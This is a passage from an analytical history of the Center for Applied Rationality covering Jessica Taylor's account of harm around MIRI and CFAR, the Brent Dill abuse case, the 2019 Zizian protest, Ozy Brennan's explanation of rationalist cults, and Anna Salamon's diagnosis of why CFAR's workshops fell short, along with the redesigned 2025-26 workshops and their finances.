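Salamon's count covers only what happened at a workshop or soon after it, so it leaves out people such as Jessica Taylor, who became ill after years in the surrounding community. In January 2017 CFAR cited Taylor as a success because a 2015 workshop had helped bring her to MIRI as a researcher. That October she had a psychotic break. She spent one to two weeks in hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months. She described this in October 2021 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), after a former member of the research group Leverage had published an account of psychological harm there. Taylor argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

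Much of Taylor's account concerns MIRI. In 2017 its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner than before, and much of its research became secret. They told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her because an open discussion among rationalists might make it arrive sooner. By the time she became psychotic and believed she could destroy the world with subtle movements of her mind, she had spent more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy it.

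Taylor discusses CFAR mainly in connection with "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix faults in their thinking. She says that people with more standing debugged those with less and wouldn't have accepted the same from them. A friend of hers remarked that every conversation with Salamon turned into Salamon debugging you. Taylor had also heard that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with discussions of conflicts that could end with someone leaving. If so, staff might have treated an employee's disagreement with a colleague as a fault in the employee's thinking.

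Taylor also asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later told her that some people had that plan, but that the group usually accepted people who didn't change themselves.

Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. A fourth person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, stole the worker's car and went to jail. Taylor doesn't say how many people belonged to this circle, so the rate of such cases can't be calculated from her account, and she acknowledges that they are hard to attribute to either organisation. She thought most of CFAR's techniques weren't bad, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

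Scott Alexander, the writer and psychiatrist who had doubted the benefits of "extreme rationality" in 2009, answered that Taylor had left out the most important cause. He wrote that she and most or perhaps all of the others belonged either to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, or to an offshoot of that circle. According to Alexander, people in the circle encouraged one another to distrust MIRI and CFAR, take psychedelic drugs and avoid psychiatrists. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Kosoy, a MIRI-funded research associate, said she was sorry about what Taylor had gone through but doubted the comparison with Leverage, because she saw much more evidence of bad faith there.

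Taylor's account is more reliable on what she went through than on what caused it. She says she had been taking psychedelics to try to fix several deep problems at once. The themes of her delusions clearly came from MIRI, but people who become psychotic often build delusions out of their surroundings, so the themes don't identify the cause. Alexander's explanation doesn't fully clear MIRI and CFAR either, because people who have been told that the world is at stake, and that they can rebuild their minds to save it, may be easier for a more extreme group to recruit.

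### The complaints about Brent Dill

CFAR published an account of its own failure in the case of Brent Dill. Dill joined LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. CFAR's March 2019 review lists two workshops he attended as a participant, three programmes where he was a volunteer or contractor, two alumni reunions and at least three parties after workshops.

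Several of the staff were friends with Dill. Many found him manipulative at times, and they kept him out of a number of events, but case by case, without a formal policy. He told more than one of them that he meant to take "control of CFAR", which at the time mostly struck them as a harmless offer of help. Nobody searched online for his old writing, which CFAR says might have shown them that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

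In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at ESPR, its European summer camp for secondary-school students. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. The student doesn't feel harmed, and CFAR believes no student was harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but let him keep attending other events, a decision it now considers a mistake.

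In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners accused him of abuse before the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel consisted of a CFAR employee and two outside volunteers. That April it advised against banning him. It left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy, so the leaders who had to decide didn't learn that anyone had accused him of abuse, and they followed the advice. CFAR later wrote that the report "largely read like a pro-Brent press release" and that its leaders should have noticed. Dill came to at least two more parties, and people who knew that a panel had looked into him could reasonably have taken him to be safe.

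In September 2018, three posts on the website Medium publicised allegations against Dill. CFAR disbanded the panel on 21 September and apologised. Its executive director, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, blamed CFAR, rather than the volunteers, for any lack of resources and oversight, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR skipped its fundraiser that year and ran short of money in 2019.

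CFAR considers the allegations credible and believes that Dill abused at least two partners physically, sexually and emotionally. This is CFAR's judgement, not a court's finding. The pseudonymous blogger Defender (2026) disputes the public story in *Brent Dill*, saying that everyone close to the matter concedes that Dill's own version is accurate. But Defender adds that nobody who knows the full story will vouch for it publicly, so readers have little to weigh against CFAR's account.

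In its review, CFAR blamed two main failings. It had spent a lot of time on the curriculum and little on vetting volunteers and guests, and it had relied on its staff's judgement where it needed procedures that would work even if someone was manipulating the staff. For example, the panel had no policy on when to contact more of an accused person's former partners. CFAR adopted new rules to make it easier for staff to veto an invitation. The employee who had passed on Dill's request left in November 2018.

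CFAR knows of no serious harm that Dill did as a result of his involvement with it. But many people said they had met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they had seen him at one. CFAR's staff also reported that he had tried to get them to ignore their gut reactions to him. They taught others to take such reactions seriously, but knowing the techniques was not enough to protect them from someone who was also a friend.

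The review is unusually frank and names specific mistakes. But CFAR investigated itself and took six months to publish the details, although its staff must have known from the start which events Dill had helped at and which staff members were his friends.

Sabien left CFAR at about this time, and his handling of the affair had drawn criticism. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* once linked his departure to the affair, but Salamon (2020) wrote to correct this, explaining that he had already given notice.

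### The 2019 protest at Westminster Woods

On the afternoon of 15 November 2019, protesters blocked both entrances to Westminster Woods, a camp in Sonoma County where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. According to *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (Sonoma County Sheriff's Office, 2019), they wore black hooded robes and masks and had parked a small bus and a box truck across the driveways. After someone reported a person with a gun, a SWAT team searched the camp, where children were also staying, and deputies evacuated about fifty people. Officers found pepper spray, flyers and a written plan for the protest, but no gun.

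Deputies arrested Jack LaSota, Gwen Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham on suspicion of false imprisonment, child endangerment, conspiracy and lesser offences. The reunion went ahead the next day.

*Deputies working to identify suspects in Camp Meeker incident* (The Press Democrat) reports that police said the protesters disliked the group meeting there, but police didn't know why. SFist (2019) described the protesters' ideas about CFAR as vague. But the protesters had been accusing CFAR's leaders for months, and in December Pete Michaud, a former executive director, publicly defended Salamon against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations".

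Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had called the police and falsely reported a gun. In her 2021 account, she corrects this and says the camp's administrators made the call, though a CFAR executive had called the police about the group before. The sheriff's office also thanked the camp's staff for calling.

LaSota writes as Ziz, and outsiders came to call the people around LaSota "Zizians". Authorities have since linked the group to six deaths. According to Newsday (2026), Borhanian died in 2022 during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was killed in January 2025. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania in December 2022. A border agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

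In February 2026 seven members were in jail awaiting trial. Leatham and another member face charges over the 2022 attack, and a third member is charged with killing the landlord. Nobody has been charged over the Pennsylvania deaths, in which Zajko denies any role. LaSota, whom authorities describe as the apparent leader, was awaiting trial on gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland and on a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. Fortune (2026) reported that the Maryland trial had been put off until June. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the judge in Youngblut's case held its first hearing in more than a year in late September 2026.

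CFAR's documented connection with these events is that the group broke away from the community around CFAR and targeted it in the 2019 protest. Taylor says they left because they thought that community was corrupt. The only charges Newsday describes that concern CFAR are those over the protest, which authorities allege LaSota faked her own death to evade. The first of the deaths came three years after the protest.

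### Brennan's explanation of rationalist cults

Dill's followers, Leverage and the Zizians all came from the same fairly small community or its edges. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, asks why. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups and others who remembered the community's early years.

Brennan's explanation begins with the people the community attracts. Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that an art of thinking can make people brilliant and happy and give them a part in deciding humanity's future. This appeals especially to people with serious problems, many of whom are ill, poor or cut off from their families. They find that the community is made up of ordinary people who have no such art, and some look for a leader who claims to have it. They have also learned to distrust conventional experts and to act on their conclusions,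 even strange ones. That can work well, as when rationalists took COVID-19 seriously early on, but it is dangerous for people who took their conclusions from someone else.

Brennan found that groups whose members learned to program, wrote for the public or built things mostly stayed healthy, because they got outside feedback when they were wrong. Members of the other groups talked for hours about psychology and one another. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip. If everyone also believes that AI is about to end the world, a small personal failing can seem to have enormous consequences.

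CFAR looks like an exception, since psychology was its whole subject. Brennan thinks it never got nearly as bad as Leverage, although it sometimes blurred the line between developing classes, managing staff and giving therapy. CFAR tested new techniques on outside volunteers, usually for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to make workshop participants happier or better off.

That seems a fair account of how CFAR treated visitors, but Taylor describes something closer to the unhealthy pattern among people who stayed. Both accounts can be right. A mainline participant spent four and a half days working on her own thinking, then went back to a job and friends who had never heard of debugging. A researcher at MIRI might work, live and socialise with the people who were trying to fix her thinking, which would make it hard to follow Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and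 therapy separate. Salamon likewise thinks the workshops did the most good for people who passed through briefly. Brief visitors may also have been harmed without anyone noticing, because few people at CFAR would have known them well enough to see a change.

Brennan's ten interviews can't show that rationalists form more harmful groups than other people do, and one interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are only more interesting to read about. Brennan is least certain about the Zizians, who have no former members to interview. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose) under which people should always escalate when threatened. No court has yet tested that explanation, and CFAR's handbook contains no such advice.

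## The leaders' own explanation of the shortfall, and the new workshops

Anna Salamon agrees with her critics that CFAR fell short of its main aim. In her 2022 post *Comment reply*, she wrote that it had got less far than one might have hoped in building an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. She helped run CFAR from the start, so she knows why the staff chose particular classes. But she also has a stake in how the shortfall is explained. Trying again makes sense if CFAR failed because of mistakes that its leaders can correct, but it may not if skills of this kind are very hard to teach.

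Salamon's post answered a reader called gjm, who had offered five possible explanations for the shortfall. One was that the things holding people back are incredibly hard to change and training doesn't do much about them. Salamon discussed only the explanations that seemed at least partly right to her, and this wasn't one of them. It is the simplest explanation and close to what Scott Alexander had suspected in 2009, so she needed a reason to reject it.

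### Salamon's diagnosis

Salamon thinks CFAR rarely tested its techniques against difficult real-world work. Instructors kept a class if it convinced them, if students liked it and seemed changed by it, and if the instructors approved of the changes. They seldom asked whether the class had helped anyone make lasting progress on a hard problem. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky had once proposed that rationality teachers should have a serious job or hobby and earn at least as much respect for it as for their teaching, but CFAR relied mostly on full-time staff.

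This could have happened without anyone deciding against testing. An instructor who checks whether a class helps with real work may wait months for an unclear and possibly embarrassing answer, while one who adjusts the class until students look excited knows the same day whether she has succeeded. Salamon thinks instructors' attention naturally drifted towards exciting students, where success came sooner.

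Salamon had hoped that participants' own goals would provide the missing test. Some goals do, such as writing a working program, because the code runs or crashes whatever anyone thinks of it. But someone who wants to be a better public speaker can feel successful by learning to please an audience or ignore criticism. Salamon came to believe that most participants had goals more like the speaker's, for which the easiest way to get signs of progress is to influence others or oneself.

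She also blames mixed motives. Participants wanted to seem impressive or win an instructor's favour, instructors wanted influence, and organisations wanted recruits whose behaviour they could predict. Even people with nobody to impress could misuse the techniques. Many asked for help shortening their burnouts and idle periods, and she suspects that some were protecting current plans that they needed to reconsider.

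Fear of AI should have helped, because anyone trying to prevent human extinction needs techniques that work. But the staff couldn't tell within a few months whether a class had made AI safer. They could quickly see whether participants were choosing careers in AI safety, admired the staff or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon says these signals influenced her more than she realised.

Her main example is internal double crux. She developed it partly by thinking about how mathematicians read a proof, questioning themselves until they can see why the theorem has to be true. She then led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She gave the technique a prominent place in the AIRCS and Summer Fellows programmes, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take the danger seriously. A class can do equally well by that measure if it talks people into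 a belief without helping them understand the evidence.

At AIRCS she also avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept her views to herself when they might sound foolish or conflict with MIRI's. She reasoned that because MIRI's research was secret, participants had to judge its quality by how well the staff seemed to think. This failed the test of openness she had set for CFAR in 2016, because hiding one's ignorance works only on people who don't know about it.

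The research programmes gave better feedback. In a class on using Focusing in research, Edward Kmett, the functional programmer who joined MIRI, made a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for a while.

Salamon called her post "personal guesswork" and described mainly her own part, without consulting most of her former colleagues. Her admissions are believable because they are embarrassing. They are good evidence that the wish to persuade people affected what CFAR taught, but weaker evidence that this was why CFAR fell short. CFAR's 2015 study, well before AIRCS began, had already detected no improvement in participants' reasoning, though it measured reasoning poorly.

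### Narrative syncing

In *Narrative Syncing*, Salamon gives that name to sentences whose main purpose is to settle how a group will think or talk, rather than to describe something outside it. Children who say "the sand is lava" are agreeing on the rules of a game, and someone who says "we don't shout around here" may be setting a rule too. Such sentences are useful, but they can interfere with a group's thinking when people mistake them for information.

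Salamon's example is Alec, a composite of several AIRCS participants, who asks which careers would help with AI risk. When she says she isn't sure and encourages him to work out his own view, he gets frustrated and wonders why he came. When she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organisations, he is content, but she feels "vaguely dirty". She later concluded that he had really been asking which careers would make the group accept him as a committed member. Her career advice sounded like a judgement about what makes AI safer, but he could take it as an offer of membership.

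She sees two dangers in this. Alec may become more confident that machine learning is the right career when he has only learned what the group approves of. And people who doubt it may keep quiet because disagreeing would look disloyal. A comment on *Narrative Syncing* suggests checking whether people feel pressure not to differ. A forecast of rain creates no such pressure, since nobody minds if you bet against it.

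One reader thought this confusion was uncommon and not very interesting. The reader's example was a go club, whose members will give you advice that both improves your game and helps you fit in. That is a fair reply for go, where players who follow bad advice soon lose, but Alec might follow bad advice about AI safety for years before anyone could tell.

Salamon believes urgency also narrowed her interest in people. In *What's going on at CFAR*, she recalls being scared about AI all the time. She paid most attention to participants who might do good safety research, give money, organise alumni or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to care much about those with unfamiliar practical skills or ways of doing research, though they might have taught CFAR something. She thinks alumni learned to judge one another in the same way.

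### Rival explanations

CFAR may have failed because it measured too little to learn which classes worked. This explanation overlaps with Salamon's diagnosis but doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since even well-intentioned instructors would have been guessing without controlled tests. When a reader of *More details on CFAR's new workshops* asked why CFAR didn't try weekly courses, more coaching or "clearly measurable experiments", Salamon defended the workshop format at length but didn't address the experiments.

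Poor measurement also made it hard for outsiders to help. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a question session with the staff, Ben Pace complained that the community's best-known independent writers wouldn't have learned anything from CFAR's exploration. The reply was that CFAR's main goal included producing people who could create such knowledge, and that this needed strengthening. If the staff had published more of their trials and failures, those writers could have looked for mistakes while the work was going on.

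In the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Adele, who had raised the subject of psychosis, thought the skills took far longer to learn than a workshop allows. She thought the people who had become much more rational had spent about ten times as long on it. Salamon told another reader, who had asked about the format, that a seven-day workshop seems to achieve only a little more than one of four and a half days, because people get tired. But she also reported good results from groups that met three or four times over a year and a half, which suggests that Adele was right about needing more time.

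An instructor at the Texas workshop in January 2026 wasn't optimistic about teaching someone 19 skills from scratch, but had the more modest hope of finding people who had 17 and teaching them the missing two. If the missing two are different for everyone, a workshop might help most participants without producing a large average gain on any one test.

Another possibility is that CFAR tried to produce exceptional thinkers before it could reliably teach the basics. During the planning stage, some people in the founders' circle imagined clubs and schools for hundreds of thousands of people. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson that someone with little training could read aloud to a group. It covered the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it. By 2012 the organisers had turned to small groups, but they still hoped for dramatic results.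 Salamon now says that the curriculum was "fairly cool" but never led to superpowers.

In *CFAR’s todo list re: our workshops*, she passes on a complaint from the head of another maths programme for young people that the SPARC summer camp or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel about rationality seemed to make students impatient with textbooks and too fond of quick insights. She heard this second-hand some years ago and warns that she may have the details wrong.

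A participant in a 2018 workshop run by MIRI and CFAR has come to think that emotional blocks are the main reason people make bad decisions. He regards murphyjitsu as a way to work around the fear of failure, and would rather treat the fear itself, as several other kinds of retreat try to. He thinks CFAR didn't move far enough towards therapy, though some other critics thought it had moved too far. Salamon replied that the other retreats had found something valuable but were much worse at reasoning carefully about causes, and that she wanted to combine both strengths.

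Adele also suspected that the workshops' main benefit was meeting people. Salamon disagrees because, she says, alumni have a recognisable set of skills they didn't arrive with. For example, someone might want to mow the lawn on Thanksgiving when their mower is broken and the shops are closed. Most people would think it impossible, and alumni might also give up, but they would usually realise that they could phone gardeners and offer to rent a mower. Salamon and a former colleague noticed such habits in alumni months and years later. However, they knew who had attended, and resourceful people may be more likely to sign up. The 2015 study counts slightly against Adele's view, since participants' satisfaction with their social lives hardly changed.

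### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The wish to persuade distorted the teaching | Participants move towards their own instructor's opinions, whatever those are |
| CFAR measured too little | Classes that win controlled tests work better than those that staff and students prefer |
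| The skills take too long to learn | The same hours of teaching, spread over months, produce larger gains |
| CFAR neglected the basics | A course on a few simple skills helps more than the full curriculum |
| Emotional blocks are the main obstacle | A course devoted to emotions improves decisions more than CFAR's mixture |
| The benefit comes from meeting people | A gathering of similar people without classes helps just as much |
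| Training can do very little | No version beats a waiting list on records or tests a year later |

Most of these experiments would be too large for CFAR. If the classes add 0.15 standard deviations to the benefit of a pleasant gathering, researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 25 people at each event, that would take 28 workshops and 28 gatherings.

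CFAR could more easily test whether participants adopt their instructors' opinions. It could choose instructors who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, assign participants to them at random, and have them teach a general technique without arguing for their own forecasts. Participants would give anonymous forecasts before and after the workshop. If each group's forecasts moved towards its own instructor's, the participants would be picking up opinions that nobody had given them reasons for. A strong effect might show up after a few workshops.

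### How the new workshops differ

Salamon went ahead without such evidence. CFAR tested new material at a short workshop in June 2025, then held the two pilots in California and Texas. About two-thirds of the content, including double crux, comes from the old workshops. Most of the changes correspond to faults that Salamon had identified.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff depended on CFAR for their income and sense of purpose | All instructors work very part-time |
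| Participants deferred to instructors | Staff present themselves as fellow hobbyists |
| Techniques had too little contact with outside work | More on craftsmanship and feedback |
| Verbal reasoning overpowered other parts of the mind | No internal double crux at mainline workshops |
| Recruitment influenced the teaching | CFAR no longer aims to recruit for AI safety |
| Workshops might trigger mania or psychosis | CFAR advises people with a history of either not to come, and asks everyone not to bring recreational drugs |

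Many of CFAR's staff used to work more than sixty hours a week. Salamon compares the harm to what touring bands suffer, because the staff did intense emotional work while exhausted and had to keep going. CFAR now has about eight curriculum developers, who test exercises on volunteers every week and have other things in their lives. This is close to Yudkowsky's old safeguard, and it should also make it easier for them to admit that CFAR isn't working, because fewer of them would lose their livelihood if it closed.

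Salamon wants the workshops to feel like a "rationality hobbyist convention", with visitors from several schools of thought. Instructors have practised particular exercises but shouldn't expect participants to believe them. She compares this to chess, where players who choose the moves that look good to them find out from their opponent what was wrong with their thinking. If they play a friend's moves instead, they learn less when those fail, because they never knew the reasons for them. She also worries that people who get used to letting instructors rearrange their minds may later defer to a cult leader.

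Much of the new material concerns what Salamon calls "who-ness". She has no exact definition, but she means something like a person's pride in what they do and sense of being its author. For example, people often have more energy for a project after someone notices a detail they worked hard on. One class covers pride, and another draws on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The Carnegie class seems somewhat at odds with her complaint that CFAR's past participants too often learned to influence people.

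Another class covers question substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face. Participants write down the shortcuts they used to judge somebody, then talk to that person and find out how accurate their judgment was. This gives them the quick check that many older exercises lacked.

But Salamon admits that the workshops still don't have enough of this. She contrasts them with Burning Man, where people experiment with their identities but may also have to repair an electronic sculpture in the desert after a windstorm. Whether the sculpture works doesn't depend on how much they feel they have grown. CFAR has found no equivalent, and Salamon reports only "minor progress" in turning participants' attention outwards. The main fault she identified in 2022 is therefore one of those she has done least to correct.

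### Results and money since the restart

In posts from December 2025, Salamon says she can't explain how the workshops change people, or check whether harmful changes come along with the good ones. She and some colleagues suspect that the old techniques made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise, study textbooks or work contentedly at a steady job. One person replied that they had exercised substantially more after CFAR, and another that its techniques had helped them keep up an exercise habit.

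She is more confident that CFAR has stopped trying to do things to its participants, a problem she marks as "looks solved". Her evidence is that in November she felt relaxed with the participants, who seemed to find the event friendly, and that other instructors enjoyed themselves too. One of them, Jack Carroll, said he had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war". He later said he had exaggerated, but that he used to hide between classes because he felt he had to represent CFAR. He added that his social anxiety had also eased.

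Relaxed instructors may well treat people better, but in 2022 Salamon blamed CFAR for relying on this kind of evidence, namely what students liked and what instructors enjoyed seeing. Such evidence would not reassure Duncan Sabien, who distrusts some of the people involved. Salamon has also disclosed that CFAR may bring back its co-founder Valentine Smith as an instructor, seven years after it said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer role. She has worked closely with him for two years in a related group and found the work "comfortable, wholesome, and generative".

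The fullest account of the Texas workshop by a participant is *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. In the sessions the participant enjoyed most, an instructor gave a small group examples for about twenty minutes, then the group practised in pairs for about forty. The participant found the classes uneven and some of the theory too hard to follow, but thought practising with a partner was much more useful than reading about cruxes.

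The clearest gain came during Questing, when instructors' advice on a research problem saved the participant at least twenty hours of work. The participant could probably have got similar advice elsewhere, but doubted that the problem would have come up in a less open setting. The trip might not have been worth the time, since flying in from Australia took a day. This account fits the view that much of the value comes from the people, though the participant also credits the classes with at least two new skills.

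The pilots lost money. CFAR charged $2,000 for them to people who were under 25 or earned less than $75,000 a year, and up to $5,000 to those who earned more than $170,000. The November workshop had about 25 participants and lost about $28,400, or roughly $1,100 per participant. CFAR expected to run about four workshops in 2026 and lose $130,600 on them. Its winter fundraiser fell short, and it then announced only two workshops, the one in Texas and one in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* describes much the same mixture of old and new classes. No results from the autumn workshop seem to be public.

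CFAR's finances matter to Salamon's diagnosis because a large majority of its donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because it recruited for MIRI. Effective altruists also accepted the $3,900 fee more readily because they expected the workshops to help them do more good. Salamon has stopped making either appeal and says she would rather close CFAR than resume them. This removes a strong incentive to persuade participants, but CFAR hasn't yet shown that it can cover its costs without those appeals.

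She says her own motives relate to AI safety in some ways and not in others. CFAR itself no longer works backwards from any AI goal, whether finding researchers or influencing policy. She hopes that people who learn to trust their own judgement, and to check whether their work does visible good, will be less inclined to help AI companies, but she calls this "only a hope".
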